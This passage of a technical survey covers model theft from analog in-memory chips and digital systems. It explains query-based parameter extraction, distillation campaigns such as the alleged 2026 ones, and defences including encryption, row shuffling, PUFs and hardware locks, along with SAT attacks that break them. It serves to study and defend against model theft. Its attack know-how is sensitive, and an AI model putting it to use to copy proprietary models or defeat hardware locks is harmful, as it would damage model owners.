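Suppose someone writes the weights 5, 2 and −1 into an analog chip, and the chip's errors change them to 5.2, 1.9 and −1.1. The three questions from the start of this section now get the answers 7.1, 0.8 and 4.1. Solving the equations as before gives the effective weights, 5.2, 1.9 and −1.1, which the user can run on an ordinary computer.

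Device binding doesn't prevent this attack, just as it doesn't prevent power analysis, because the recovered parameters include the chip's errors and the attacker can add the chip's converter offsets to the copy. Low-precision weights don't necessarily help the owner either. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues reduced the weights of Llama-7B, an openly available language model, from 16 bits to 4, and their attack found the model's width with the same number of queries.

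A version of the three-weight calculation has worked on a real analog chip, though with more access than a paying user has. Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024), in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, ran an image-recognition network on an IBM phase-change chip. They recorded the inputs and outputs of each layer and calculated the weights that best explained them:

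Ĝ = the G that minimizes Σ_b ‖G x_b − y_b‖

Here x_b is one recorded input to the layer, y_b is the noisy output, and G is the table of weights. Lammie and colleagues used the calculated weights to design misleading images, which fooled the chip more often than images designed on a simulator of a typical chip. This suggests that the weights captured some of that particular chip's errors. They did not try to copy the model. Someone who sees only the final answers can't calculate each layer's weights this way.

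### How noise multiplies the queries

An attacker can reduce random noise by repeating each question and averaging the answers, just as a thief can by averaging repeated readings of the cells. But the noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of repeats, so cutting it from 1% to 0.01%, a factor of 100, takes 100² = 10,000 repeats.

The next table applies this to the attacks described above, using the price and speed Tramèr and colleagues reported for Amazon: a hundredth of a cent and about 100 milliseconds per query.

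| Model | Queries without noise | Queries with 10,000 repeats | Price | Time, one query after another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit recognizer on Amazon, 650 parameters | 650 | 6.5 million | $650 | 7.5 days |
| ReLU network from 2020, 100,000 parameters | 3 million | 30 billion | $3 million | 95 years |
| Eight-layer network, 6,800 parameters | 300 million | 3 trillion | $300 million | 9,500 years |

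The last two rows are probably too favorable to the attacker, because even after 10,000 repeats the answers are accurate to only about four digits, while the original attacks had about 16.

Measuring slopes makes the noise worse. The attacker asks two questions a small step apart and divides the difference between the answers by the step, so noise of σ in each answer becomes √2 × σ / step in the slope. Suppose the inputs, outputs and slopes are all around 1, and the noise is 1%. With a step of 0.001, measuring a slope to within 0.01 takes 2 million repeats. A step of 0.1 reduces this to 200, but is more likely to cross another kink and give the wrong slope.

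Finding a kink also requires a long series of correct decisions. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes an attack that used a side channel to decide whether a neuron was active. Locating one kink took about 40 of these decisions. If each decision is right 85.9% of the time, only 0.2% of the kinks are located correctly (0.859⁴⁰). To locate 90% of them correctly, each decision would have to be right about 99.7% of the time.

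Theoretical results for language models are similar. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies attention, the mechanism that language models use to relate words to one another. Its exact method for recovering the parameters can fail if the answers contain even a tiny error. Another version works with approximate answers, but it tolerates less error as the model gets wider.

Analog noise is still a weaker defence than noise a provider adds deliberately. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues tested added noise that stays the same whenever someone repeats a prompt, so averaging can't remove it.

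### Converters, drift and query limits

Because the chip's converters round to fixed steps, a slight change in the input may leave the output the same or make it jump, and each jump could look like a kink. Noise can help. The converter in the introduction's example always reads a steady 10.4 µA as 10. If the current fluctuates by about half a step, the converter sometimes reads 9 or 11, and the average of many readings comes close to 10.4.

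The same method works on a chip that returns only a label. When an input is near the border between two classes, noise makes the label change from run to run, and how often it changes shows how close the input is. But each layer of a deep network rounds its results before passing them on, so averaging the final answers can't undo all the rounding.

Drift limits how long the attacker can keep averaging. The least demanding attack in the table would take 7.5 days, and in that time the weights may change by more than the 0.01% the attacker is aiming for. Lammie and colleagues could recalculate the weights whenever the weights had drifted, but they warn that an attacker without access to the layers can't compensate effectively without knowing exactly when the chip was programmed. Repeating a few reference questions would show the attacker that the answers had shifted, but not which weights had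 changed.

A service can also limit the number of queries or look for suspicious patterns. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues point out that attackers can spread their queries over many accounts and that detection methods are often easy to evade. Extra accounts are less useful against a model that exists on only one chip, because they all share that chip's time. If a service runs the same master file on many chips, an attacker could also average over the chips. Their individual errors would partly cancel, and the result would be closer to the programmed weights than to those of any one chip.

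Nobody appears to have published a test of recovering a model's parameters from an analog chip through queries alone. In 2022, Wang and colleagues knew of no model extraction of any kind on such chips. Judging from the digital results, the attack should work on a linear model or a very small network, about the size of the models some analog sensors run. A paying user probably couldn't copy a deep network exactly, because of the noise and rounding rather than the binding of the weights to the device. But the chip's own answers vary from run to run, so a thief may not need an exact copy and can instead train a new model to imitate those answers.

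## Distillation from bought or stolen access

A thief who only wants a model that behaves like the original can make one by distillation, without the original's weights or chip. Hinton, who named mortal computation, co-wrote the 2015 paper that set out distillation. In a 2022 paper, he suggested using it to pass on what one mortal machine has learned to a machine with different hardware. An owner could also use it this way to replace an ageing chip.

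### From prompts to a trained student

In distillation, the original model is called the teacher and the imitation the student. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, describe the usual procedure for language models:

1. The thief chooses prompts that cover whatever the student should learn, such as math problems or programming tasks.
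2. The thief sends them to the teacher and stores the answers.
3. A training program adjusts the student's weights until it gives the stored answers a high probability.

Good prompts take a lot of work to write, so Libon and colleagues count them separately from queries. A thief with few prompts can still send each one several times.

The error that the training program tries to reduce, called the loss, depends on how much the teacher reveals. If it reveals a probability for every possible next token, the loss for one token is

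L = −Σ_k p_k ln q_k

where p_k is the teacher's probability for token k and q_k is the student's. Suppose a text begins "The soup is". The teacher gives "hot" a probability of 0.7, "cold" 0.2 and "salty" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The loss is 0.99. Training lowers it towards 0.80, the minimum, which the student reaches when its probabilities match the teacher's.

Most services return only text. The thief then sees a single token, say "hot", and the loss is −ln 0.4 = 0.92. For a whole answer, the losses of the tokens add up:

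L = −Σ_t ln q(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1})

Here x is the prompt, y_t is the token at position t, and q is the probability the student gives that token based on the prompt and the tokens before it. The thief can't learn the teacher's second choice from one answer. But if the thief asks ten times and gets "hot" seven times, "cold" twice and "salty" once, the average loss is 0.99 again. Hiding the probabilities therefore makes distillation less efficient without preventing it. Newer methods, such as the one in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026), are designed to extract more from a teacher when only its outputs are available.

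Neither formula contains the teacher's weights, conductances or converter offsets. The chip's errors affect the student only by changing the teacher's answers, and the student can learn any consistent mistakes. The student's weights suit whatever hardware the thief chose. Büchel and colleagues used the same technique in the other direction, training students for analog chips from digital teachers.

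Binding the weights to a device gives no direct protection against distillation. Analog noise also hinders distillation less than it hinders exact parameter recovery, because language model output is usually partly random anyway and training averages over many examples.

### The campaigns of 2026

All the large-scale evidence comes from digital models, and much of it consists of accusations. In February 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese firms of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) puts the total at over 16 million exchanges:

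| Firm | Alleged exchanges | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning with tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use |

DeepSeek allegedly prompted Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria. Another model can learn from such grades by trial and error, without copying Claude's answers. MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic released a new model, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model.

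Anthropic says it identified the firms from network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. Its post doesn't include the underlying logs, so outsiders can't check the totals it gives. The company also has a commercial interest in the matter and uses the post to argue for export controls on chips.

Other American developers made similar accusations that month. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security, and Google reported an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini models, according to Lawfare. In June, Anthropic wrote a letter accusing operators affiliated with Alibaba of the largest distillation attack it had seen. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes the letter, based on a Reuters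 report.

In an April memo that Lawfare quotes, the White House also accused foreign entities, mainly based in China, of industrial-scale distillation. A joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI released on September 8, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It accuses them of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge.

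According to the advisory, the companies reach the models through cloud providers, through resellers that strip out data about the user, and through a gray market of proxies known as "transfer stations". They buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers. If a provider blocks one route, their software switches to another. They also get models to write out their reasoning, and they check the answers for signs that a provider has tampered with them.

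The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out, so that entry could apply only to a later version of V3.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation the next day, saying it had no basis in fact or law. In its statement, translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry calls distillation a neutral method used throughout the industry and accuses Washington of double standards because American companies also distill Chinese models. At least one American lab, Thinking Machines, has used outputs from a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to tune its own Inkling model, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

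Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, is the best evidence from outside the dispute. It shows that distilling American models has become mainstream industrial practice in China. Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal. The documents don't establish how many fraudulent accounts or exchanges there were, and those figures still come only from the accusers.

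Distillation is also hard to prove from the finished model. In July, a White House official accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, but hours later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot's new Kimi K3 had learned from OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). By September 30, OpenAI was making the accusation itself, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

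### How much ability the student gains

A student model can sound like its teacher without being equally capable. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) reports that students from two openly available model families, Qwen and Llama, gave answers closer in meaning to a teacher's after training on that teacher's answers. Programs trained to tell teacher and student apart became less successful but could still do so to some extent. This is good evidence of imitation, but similar answers to ordinary prompts don't show that the student can solve hard problems.

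The evidence is stronger for particular skills. Libon and colleagues report that student models trained on leading reasoning models can do well on math and coding tests at a fraction of the usual training cost. The teacher's written reasoning helps because it shows the student how to break a problem into steps. The training set can be small. Reuters describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

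None of these studies shows a student reproducing everything a leading model can do, and Reuters concludes that distillation can't do this. Kimi K3 may be an example of this shortfall. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that it came close to the leading Western models on popular benchmarks but was far behind in math and in an independent British test of cyber skills. That pattern would fit a model that learned selected skills from a teacher, but it doesn't prove distillation, since a developer can tune a model to popular benchmarks in other ways.

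Opinions differ on how much distillation contributed. The advisory calls it the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. Florian Brand, an engineer at the AI company Prime Intellect, told MarketWatch that it is only a small part of training. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks Moonshot clearly distilled Claude, but that this is nowhere near the whole explanation because the model is also very large, at 2.8 trillion weights.

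A rough calculation supports the view that distillation can't replace ordinary training. If each of the 16 million alleged exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, the three firms collected 16 billion tokens between them. By Brown and colleagues' figures, even a 1.5-billion-weight model took about 10 trillion tokens to train, so the firms' total would be less than 0.2% of that. A student therefore needs a base model that already has a broad command of language, though anyone can download one.

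Distillation also needs computing power. Büchel and colleagues used roughly 22,000 processor-hours to distill their model of more than 3 billion weights. A student model 20 times larger would need about 20 times as much for the same text. Training on a few thousand answers takes far less computing power, and a small team could afford it.

Narrow models are easier to copy completely. *DistillGuard* (2026) cites work from 2020 in which copies of language models tuned for classification or question answering performed nearly as well as the originals. Today's analog chips mostly run even narrower models. A chip that detects speech or sorts photographs into ten classes performs only one task, so a student model that learns this task can do everything a customer would pay for.

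### Limiting who can ask

A service can cap queries per account, but the alleged campaigns spread sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts, or about 670 each. If the campaigns lasted 100 days, which is only a guess, the average account sent about seven prompts a day, like an ordinary customer. The traffic was probably uneven across accounts, since Anthropic says Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges.

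Identity checks should make new accounts harder to get. Anthropic has tightened them for its student, security research and startup programs, because accounts were easiest to get through those programs. But a thief can also rent access from a reseller. Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed distillation requests with those of other customers, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them.

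Watching for patterns across accounts seems more promising. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists some of the signs in the advisory, including accounts that run day and night and new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum use. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. But MiniMax had already collected answers from Anthropic's model, and a ban could not take them back. No one outside the companies can say how many campaigns go unnoticed.

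Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection methods improve, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Better detection could slow future distillation, but models already distilled keep the abilities they have gained.

### Hiding or altering the answers

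Because written reasoning is useful training material, providers now hide some of it. Libon and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic show users summaries of some models' reasoning instead of the full text. Anthropic says DeepSeek responded by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, and that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Anthropic doesn't say how well either method worked.

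A provider can also show users reasoning that is poor training data. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes rewriting a model's normal reasoning before the user sees it. Student models trained on the rewritten text became less accurate, including two already capable ones with 4 and 8 billion weights. Telling the teacher model to write unhelpful reasoning instead had little effect, and students trained on that reasoning scored within 3% of those trained on the normal text.

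Antidistillation sampling, a 2025 method by Savani and colleagues, changes the teacher's answers during generation. It uses a small stand-in student to estimate which next tokens would most harm a student trained on them, and makes the teacher produce those tokens more often. In the original tests, this reduced the real student's accuracy by about 40%, but it also reduced the teacher's by about 20%.

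Libon and colleagues tested this defence against a thief who adapts to it. They used the original setup of 5,231 school math problems, a teacher of 7 billion weights and a student of 3 billion. At the stronger settings, the altered answers had left the student worse at math than before training. But those answers often repeated themselves, and deleting the repetitions made the training useful again.

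The thief could then ask again whenever an answer was wrong. At the three weakest settings, about 10,500 queries, or two per problem, almost restored the accuracy that normal answers would have given. At the stronger settings the thief needed more queries, but so did honest users. If an altered model is right half the time, an honest user has to ask about twice to get a correct answer, and the thief can do the same without standing out.

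Some services let users write the beginning of the model's answer, though Anthropic has removed this feature from its newer models. When Libon and colleagues began every answer with the word "First", the student gained about 5 more percentage points. With enough queries, it almost fully recovered at every setting that left the teacher reasonably useful. The study covered only one defence and one kind of problem, so other defences may do better. But Libon and colleagues note that developers have mostly tested such defences against thieves who ask each question once and use whatever answer comes back.

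The advisory nevertheless recommends altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Help Net Security adds that a provider could limit how deeply the model reasons, or quietly send suspects to a weaker model. Limiting these measures to suspects spares other customers, but it depends on detecting the right accounts. A thief sent to a weaker model also can't recover the stronger model's answers by cleaning up the weaker ones.

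All of these defences would work the same way for a service running on an analog chip. They depend on the owner controlling access, so someone who has captured the device can ignore them.

### A single slow device

Device binding might help indirectly if the model exists on only one chip, since all of a thief's accounts then have to share its time. Suppose the chip answers one prompt at a time and takes 10 seconds for each. This speed is invented, since nobody has run a modern chatbot entirely on an analog chip. A thief with the device's full attention would need:

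| Number of answers | Time |
|---|---|
| 5,000 (the Shanghai project) | 14 hours |
| 100,000 (the attack Google reported) | 12 days |
| 150,000 (alleged for DeepSeek) | 17 days |
| 3.4 million (alleged for Moonshot) | 1.1 years |
| 16 million (alleged for all three firms) | 5 years |

If other customers use 90% of the chip's time, each figure grows tenfold. The delay would seriously hinder anyone collecting millions of answers, and the owner would easily notice a group of accounts that used a tenth of the machine's time for years. It would hardly hinder someone trying to copy a single skill. For a small image classifier that takes a thousandth of a second per photograph, 50,000 answers take 50 seconds of chip time.

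A slow device also limits the owner, who can't serve many customers from it. Using several chips would raise the maximum speed for both the owner and the thief. Chips that run the same master file would give nearly the same answers, so a thief could pool their answers. Chips trained separately might disagree more, but a student model could still learn from all of them if they were good at the same task.

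A slow teacher model limits only how quickly a thief can collect answers. The thief can then use the stored answers to train any number of student models, and run each one on as many ordinary computers as they have. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of computing power because they can reuse the result of one expensive query.

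## Keys and locks added to analog chips

A manufacturer can store a chip's weights in a form that is less useful to a thief who reads them, though this doesn't prevent distillation. On digital chips, the usual method is encryption.

### Why the cells can't stay encrypted

A digital chip can keep its weights encrypted in memory and decrypt them just before multiplying, but an analog array can't, because its cells compute with whatever values they hold. *Enabling Secure in-Memory Neural Network Computing by Sparse Fast Gradient Encryption* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2019) considered encrypting the cells only while the chip is idle. For every weight, the chip would have to read the cell, send the value to an encryption circuit and write the result back. It would then have to decrypt every weight the same way before it could compute again.

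A neural network uses all its layers for every input, whereas many programs need only part of the memory at a time. Cai and colleagues give write times of 101 nanoseconds per cell for resistive memory and 416 for phase-change memory. At those speeds, decrypting the roughly 138 million weights of the image network VGG-16 one cell at a time would take 14 and 57 seconds, respectively. Cells also wear out, typically after a million to 10 billion writes. If a sensor woke once a minute and rewrote every cell twice, each cell would reach a million writes in under a year.

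Encryption would also weaken the strongest form of device binding, in which a chip learns its own weights. These weights are hard to steal partly because the chip has no precise reader and no weights file. Encrypting the cells requires such a reader and turns the weights into digital numbers that anyone with the key can copy.

To reduce overhead, Cai and colleagues alter only a few weights. They calculate which weights affect the network's error most, shift each one up or down by a fixed amount, and keep the positions and directions as the key. In ResNet-101, a 101-layer image network, altering at most 20 weights per layer cut accuracy on a thousand-class test from 77.38% to 0.144%, close to guessing. The chip restores each layer just before using it and alters it again afterwards. Restoring the first layer delays the start by 1 to 4 microseconds.

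A thief who repeats the calculation on the altered network won't find most of the changed weights. In ResNet-101, the thousand most likely candidates in each layer included only 14.3% of the changed weights on average. But a thief could also look among the largest weights. In one layer of the smaller ResNet-18, the shift was 0.2, about six times the standard deviation of the weights, so many altered weights should be among the layer's largest. A thief could also read the cells once with the power off and again while each layer is running, and see which ones changed.

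The method leaves at least 99.9% of the weights in each layer unchanged, so brief retraining might repair the network without the key. Cai and colleagues didn't test this. They do acknowledge that the method wears out memory cells, and that a cell that survives a million writes would last for 500,000 inputs. They therefore recommend it for devices that run infrequently or can spread the writes over more cells.

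### The limits of digital encryption

Digital weights don't have this problem, because decrypting them doesn't wear out the memory that stores them. The best protection is to decrypt them inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the rest of the computer can't read. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) compared ten AI processors and found this feature in only two, Nvidia's H100 and H200.

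Without it, the decrypted weights may sit in ordinary memory. *DeepSteal* (2021) describes an attack that recovered a significant portion of the weights' bits from such memory. Decrypting each weight only when the processor needs it would block the attack but takes time. According to the paper, even a processor with special encryption instructions needs 8 cycles for each 16-byte block. At that rate, a single 3-gigahertz core handling one block at a time would need nearly three minutes for a terabyte, though real processors can work on many blocks at once.

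The key also has to be stored somewhere. *CRESS* (2026), which proposes a way to score hardware attacks, considers a device that keeps its encryption keys in unprotected permanent memory. Someone who buys the device can read the keys with an electron microscope, without any inside information, and then control the device. A key may be only 256 bits long, so reading it is far less work than imaging a whole model.

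*Digital in-memory compute for machine learning applications with input and model security* (Kochar and Ashok, 2025) proposes a digital chip that generates its key from its existing circuits, decrypts the model locally and protects against power analysis. The weights must still be usable when the chip multiplies with them, and encryption doesn't stop a paying user from collecting the model's answers.

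### Shuffling the rows

Another kind of lock leaves the weights unchanged but hides which input each one belongs to. In Rahman and Burleson's version, the Keyed Permutor, a circuit in front of the crossbar uses a secret key to route each input to a row, and the manufacturer stores the weights in the matching order.

Suppose a layer has three inputs and two columns:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
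| Input 1, 0.2 V | 10 µS | 40 µS |
| Input 2, 0.1 V | 30 µS | 20 µS |
| Input 3, 0.3 V | 50 µS | 10 µS |

Column 1 should carry 20 µA and column 2 should carry 13 µA. The manufacturer puts the weights for input 2 in the first row, those for input 3 in the second and those for input 1 in the third. A thief who reads the cells perfectly sees this:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 30 µS | 20 µS |
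| Row 2 | 50 µS | 10 µS |
| Row 3 | 10 µS | 40 µS |

All six values are correct, but if the thief applies the three inputs in their normal order, the columns carry 14 and 17 µA. If column 1 stands for "cat" and column 2 for "dog", the answer changes from cat to dog.

Rahman and Burleson say a full-sized array has about 2¹⁰⁹ possible keys, which would take about 2 × 10¹⁶ years to try at a billion per second. They don't derive this number, but it matches a circuit that divides 128 rows into 42 groups of three and can put the rows in each group in any of six orders, since 6⁴² is about 2¹⁰⁹. If the circuit works like this, a thief who knows the groups and can check each one separately needs only 42 × 6 = 252 tests.

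A designer can also shuffle the columns, but this adds less protection than it seems to. A thief can undo the shuffles of one layer's columns and the next layer's rows together by finding which column feeds which row.

In simulations of a 256 by 128 array, the added circuits increased delay by 5.5% and power use by 9.8%. Rahman and Burleson used made-up weights instead of a trained network and didn't try to break the lock, so their results show the lock's effect on speed and power use but not how well it protects a model. They also recommend changing the key periodically, which would require rewriting the rows in a new order.

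The channel shuffle that Huang and colleagues added to their chip design follows the same principle. *TransLinkGuard* (2024) also follows it, rearranging the weights of digital language models so that they need a separate authorization module to work.

### Finding the key with a working chip

A thief who also has a working, unlocked chip can find the order by testing it. Suppose the thief has the scrambled readout from the example but can see only column 1 of the working chip. With all three inputs on, the column carries 20 µA. The thief calculates the current for each of the six orders and finds two that give 20 µA, the correct one and one that sends all three inputs to the wrong rows. The thief then looks for an input that would produce different currents under these two orders. With only input 2 on, the current would be 3 µA under the correct order and 1 µA under the other. The thief measures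 3 µA on the working chip and so learns which order is the key.

A SAT (satisfiability) attack automates this search using a program that finds values that make a logical formula true. The program repeatedly looks for an input on which two remaining keys would give different outputs, tries it on a working chip, and discards every key that would give the wrong output. *A Neural Network-based SAT-Resilient Obfuscation Towards Enhanced Logic Locking* (2022) reports that the original 2015 attack broke six leading locks for digital circuits, often within seconds. The attacker needs a working chip and a circuit plan extracted from a locked one.

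CiMSAT adapts the attack to in-memory chips. Analog results are slightly off, so a program that required exact matches might reject the correct key. According to Sorrentino and colleagues, CiMSAT approximates how the memory behaves and tolerates consistent errors in the outputs. Its developers tested it on 176 configurations of 14 locking techniques, and it broke 90% of them within 1,000 seconds and 98% within about a day. With the recovered keys, the copied models regained high accuracy on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

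Sorrentino and colleagues conclude that a fixed key alone can't protect stored weights. They don't identify the configurations that survived. If CiMSAT needs a working chip, as other SAT attacks do, it won't help a thief who has only the cell readings from a dead one. It also targets fixed keys, so a lock that changes its key faster than the attack can find it might hold. CiMSAT doesn't remove the binding that comes from a chip's own errors, because those errors aren't a key.

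Designers of digital locks have faced SAT attacks for longer, and their experience is discouraging. Sengupta, Limaye and Sinanoglu (2021), in *Breaking CAS-Lock and Its Variants by Exploiting Structural Traces*, describe a decade in which locks and attacks were developed in response to each other. One defense scrambles the wiring so that each step of the attacker's search takes much longer. *UNTANGLE* (2021) reports that this is not enough on its own, because an attacker can simplify the problem by exploiting the fact that many different keys have the same effect.

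Other locks let each test rule out only one wrong key, so finding the right key takes far too long. But this also means that nearly all wrong keys give the right output on any particular test. Such locks protect a neural network poorly, since a thief would be satisfied with a copy that is almost always right.

### Secrets made from a chip's own variation

A thief can read a key stored in permanent memory. A physical unclonable function (PUF) avoids storing a key by turning a chip's manufacturing differences into a number, as *Unified In‐Memory Hardware Security Enabled by an Entropy Landscape* explains. For example, many cells in ordinary fast memory each settle on the same value, 0 or 1, every time the power comes on, and the pattern of values differs from chip to chip.

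Suppose a chip's PUF outputs 1011 and one of its weights is 0110. The manufacturer compares the two numbers bit by bit and stores a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 elsewhere, which gives 1101. The chip compares 1101 with its PUF output in the same way and recovers 0110. A second chip whose PUF outputs 0010 would get 1111 from the same stored number, so its weight would be 15 instead of 6.

This method doesn't let an analog array multiply by 1101 and correct the result later. Its designer can have the chip unscramble the weights before writing them into the cells, but that leaves them readable. The designer can also use the PUF as the key for another lock, such as a row shuffle. *A Lightweight PUF-Based Weights Obfuscation Technique for Secure In-Memory AI Inference* (2025) reports a design that adds less than 3% to a chip's area and withstood every attack its designers tried. But a PUF gives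 the same key every time, so a SAT attack may find the key without measuring the PUF.

Most PUFs are instead used to authenticate products. *Research on Memristors in Hardware Security* describes how a manufacturer can attach one to a product and record its responses in a database, so that a buyer can check whether the product is genuine. This can expose a counterfeit device, but a stolen model still works if nobody checks where it came from.

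In *Model‐Inversion‐Resistant Physical Unclonable Neural Network Using Vertical NAND Flash Memory*, Park, Koo and colleagues (2026) built a neural network in which one layer is a pattern of conductances unique to each chip. They deliberately only weakly erased commercial flash memory, so that small differences between the cells produced this pattern. They trained the network with the forward-forward algorithm, which Hinton introduced in the same paper as mortal computation.

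This is closer to a model deliberately bound to its device than most of the analog chips described so far. Park and colleagues report high accuracy and resistance to cloning. They also say the pattern can be concealed. Concealment matters because "unclonable" usually means that nobody can manufacture the same pattern again, but a thief who measures the layer can simulate it from the measured values without manufacturing it.

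### Ageing and watermarks

Lillis and colleagues describe a defence that relies on ageing, the small shift that each use causes in a memristor's stored value. The model gets worse with use unless an authorized party refreshes or retrains it. If each question shifted a cell by 0.0001%, the shift would reach 5% after 50,000 questions. In the simulations described earlier, 5% noise lowered the Llama model's score by between 5 and 6 points.

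This limits how long a thief can use a stolen chip and how many good answers they can collect from it. But at the same rate, a thief who needs only 5,000 answers for distillation sees a shift of just 0.5%. If all the cells age equally, a single correction factor repairs most of the damage. A thief can also read the cells on the first day. The owner has to take the chip out of service for each refresh and keep the weights or training data needed to do it.

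Watermarks help only after a theft, when the owner needs to prove ownership. Rahman and Burleson add two columns to the crossbar that hold a fixed pattern instead of weights. The owner applies known inputs to a suspect chip and checks whether these columns carry the expected currents. The columns look like all the others and can be anywhere in the array, so a thief can't easily spot them.

The network's answers don't depend on the watermark, so a complete copy of the array works with the watermark still in it. A thief who works out which columns the next layer ignores can leave them out. If the stolen weights are run in software, there are no currents to measure, though the pattern may survive in the copied numbers. A model trained by distillation never contains the watermark columns.

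### Locking digital models to hardware

Clifford and colleagues tie digital models to particular hardware, so a model doesn't have to be analog to be bound to a device. They assume a thief has the model's complete weights and design but not the authorized hardware.

Their soft locks train a network to work well in one configuration and badly in another. The training minimizes

L = L_a + λ(ε − L_u)²

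where L_a is the error in the authorized configuration, L_u is the error in the unauthorized one, ε is a high target for that second error, and λ sets how much the target matters. One version relies on pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero and which only some processors can turn into extra speed. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 network locked to 25% pruning was right 93% of the time at that level and 10% of the time at the unauthorized one, the same as guessing.

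Locks based on number formats were less reliable. A ResNet-18 locked to 16-bit numbers still classified about 28% of the photographs correctly when run with 8-bit whole numbers. Another lock was supposed to allow 8-bit whole numbers and block an 8-bit floating-point format, but it cut accuracy by 41 points in the allowed format and only 6 points more in the blocked one.

Soft locks don't slow down the authorized model. A thief can imitate the authorized configuration on other hardware, but in one test this roughly halved the speed of the language model OPT. The slowdown would matter to a company serving millions of customers, but someone who wants a private copy would probably accept it. Retraining the locked model to remove the lock took about as much computation as the original training and didn't always work.

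Hard locks scramble the weights with a fingerprint taken from the hardware. Clifford and colleagues propose three:

- The number of clock cycles that a graphics processor takes to add numbers repeatedly. This gives at most 20 bits, and two different Nvidia cards, the RTX 2080 Ti and the RTX 8000, have the same fingerprint.
- The exact rounding errors in a series of calculations. They haven't yet measured how many bits this gives.
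- The values in a chip's memory when it starts up, which is a PUF. This gives over 256 bits, but current firmware doesn't provide access to them.

The scheme scrambles the weights so that unscrambling them with the wrong fingerprint still gives numbers that look like an ordinary network's weights. The thief has to run the model to check each guess, which takes about 1.3 seconds for ResNet-18, so trying all 2²⁰ clock fingerprints would take 16 days on one machine. But a thief could probably avoid that search by trying only the fingerprints of the processors on the market.

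Unlocking one of the small test models takes about a second and happens only when the model loads. The time grows in proportion to the number of weights, so a trillion-weight model might take about a day unless many processors shared the work. Clifford and colleagues stress that none of their locks provides security on its own. The locks aren't meant to stop someone who has the authorized device, and they don't prevent model extraction.

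### What a thief has to defeat

Suppose a thief has copied all the stored values but doesn't have the original device:

| Protection | What the thief still lacks | How to get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Analog device binding | A chip with the same errors | Retune the weights for another chip, or simulate the original if the readout includes its errors |
| Row shuffle | The order of the rows | Test a working chip with the same key |
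| Encrypted digital weights | The key | Read the key from poorly protected memory |
| Digital lock with a clock fingerprint | A processor of the right type | Buy one, or try every fingerprint |
| Digital lock with a PUF | The original chip's startup pattern | No practical way by guessing |

A strong digital lock has one clear advantage over analog binding. If a single bit of an encryption key is wrong, the decrypted weights are useless, and each bit added to the key doubles the number of keys a thief has to try. With analog binding, a copy with small errors can work almost as well as the original, and the thief can keep improving it with better measurements or a little retraining.

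Analog binding does better than a digital lock when a thief can capture the weights while the chip is using them. A digital lock has to produce the true weights before the chip can multiply by them, and anyone who captures them at that point can run the model on any suitable machine. The weights on a strongly device-bound chip work properly only with that chip's errors, so the thief also has to measure those errors or retrain the copy. This extra work gets easier as measuring equipment improves, whereas breaking a 256-bit key does not.

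## Stealing the whole device

Most of the locks in the previous section assume that the thief doesn't have the original hardware. A thief who steals the working machine gets the right chip with the right errors, and possibly the key, and can use the model without copying anything.

### One machine instead of unlimited copies

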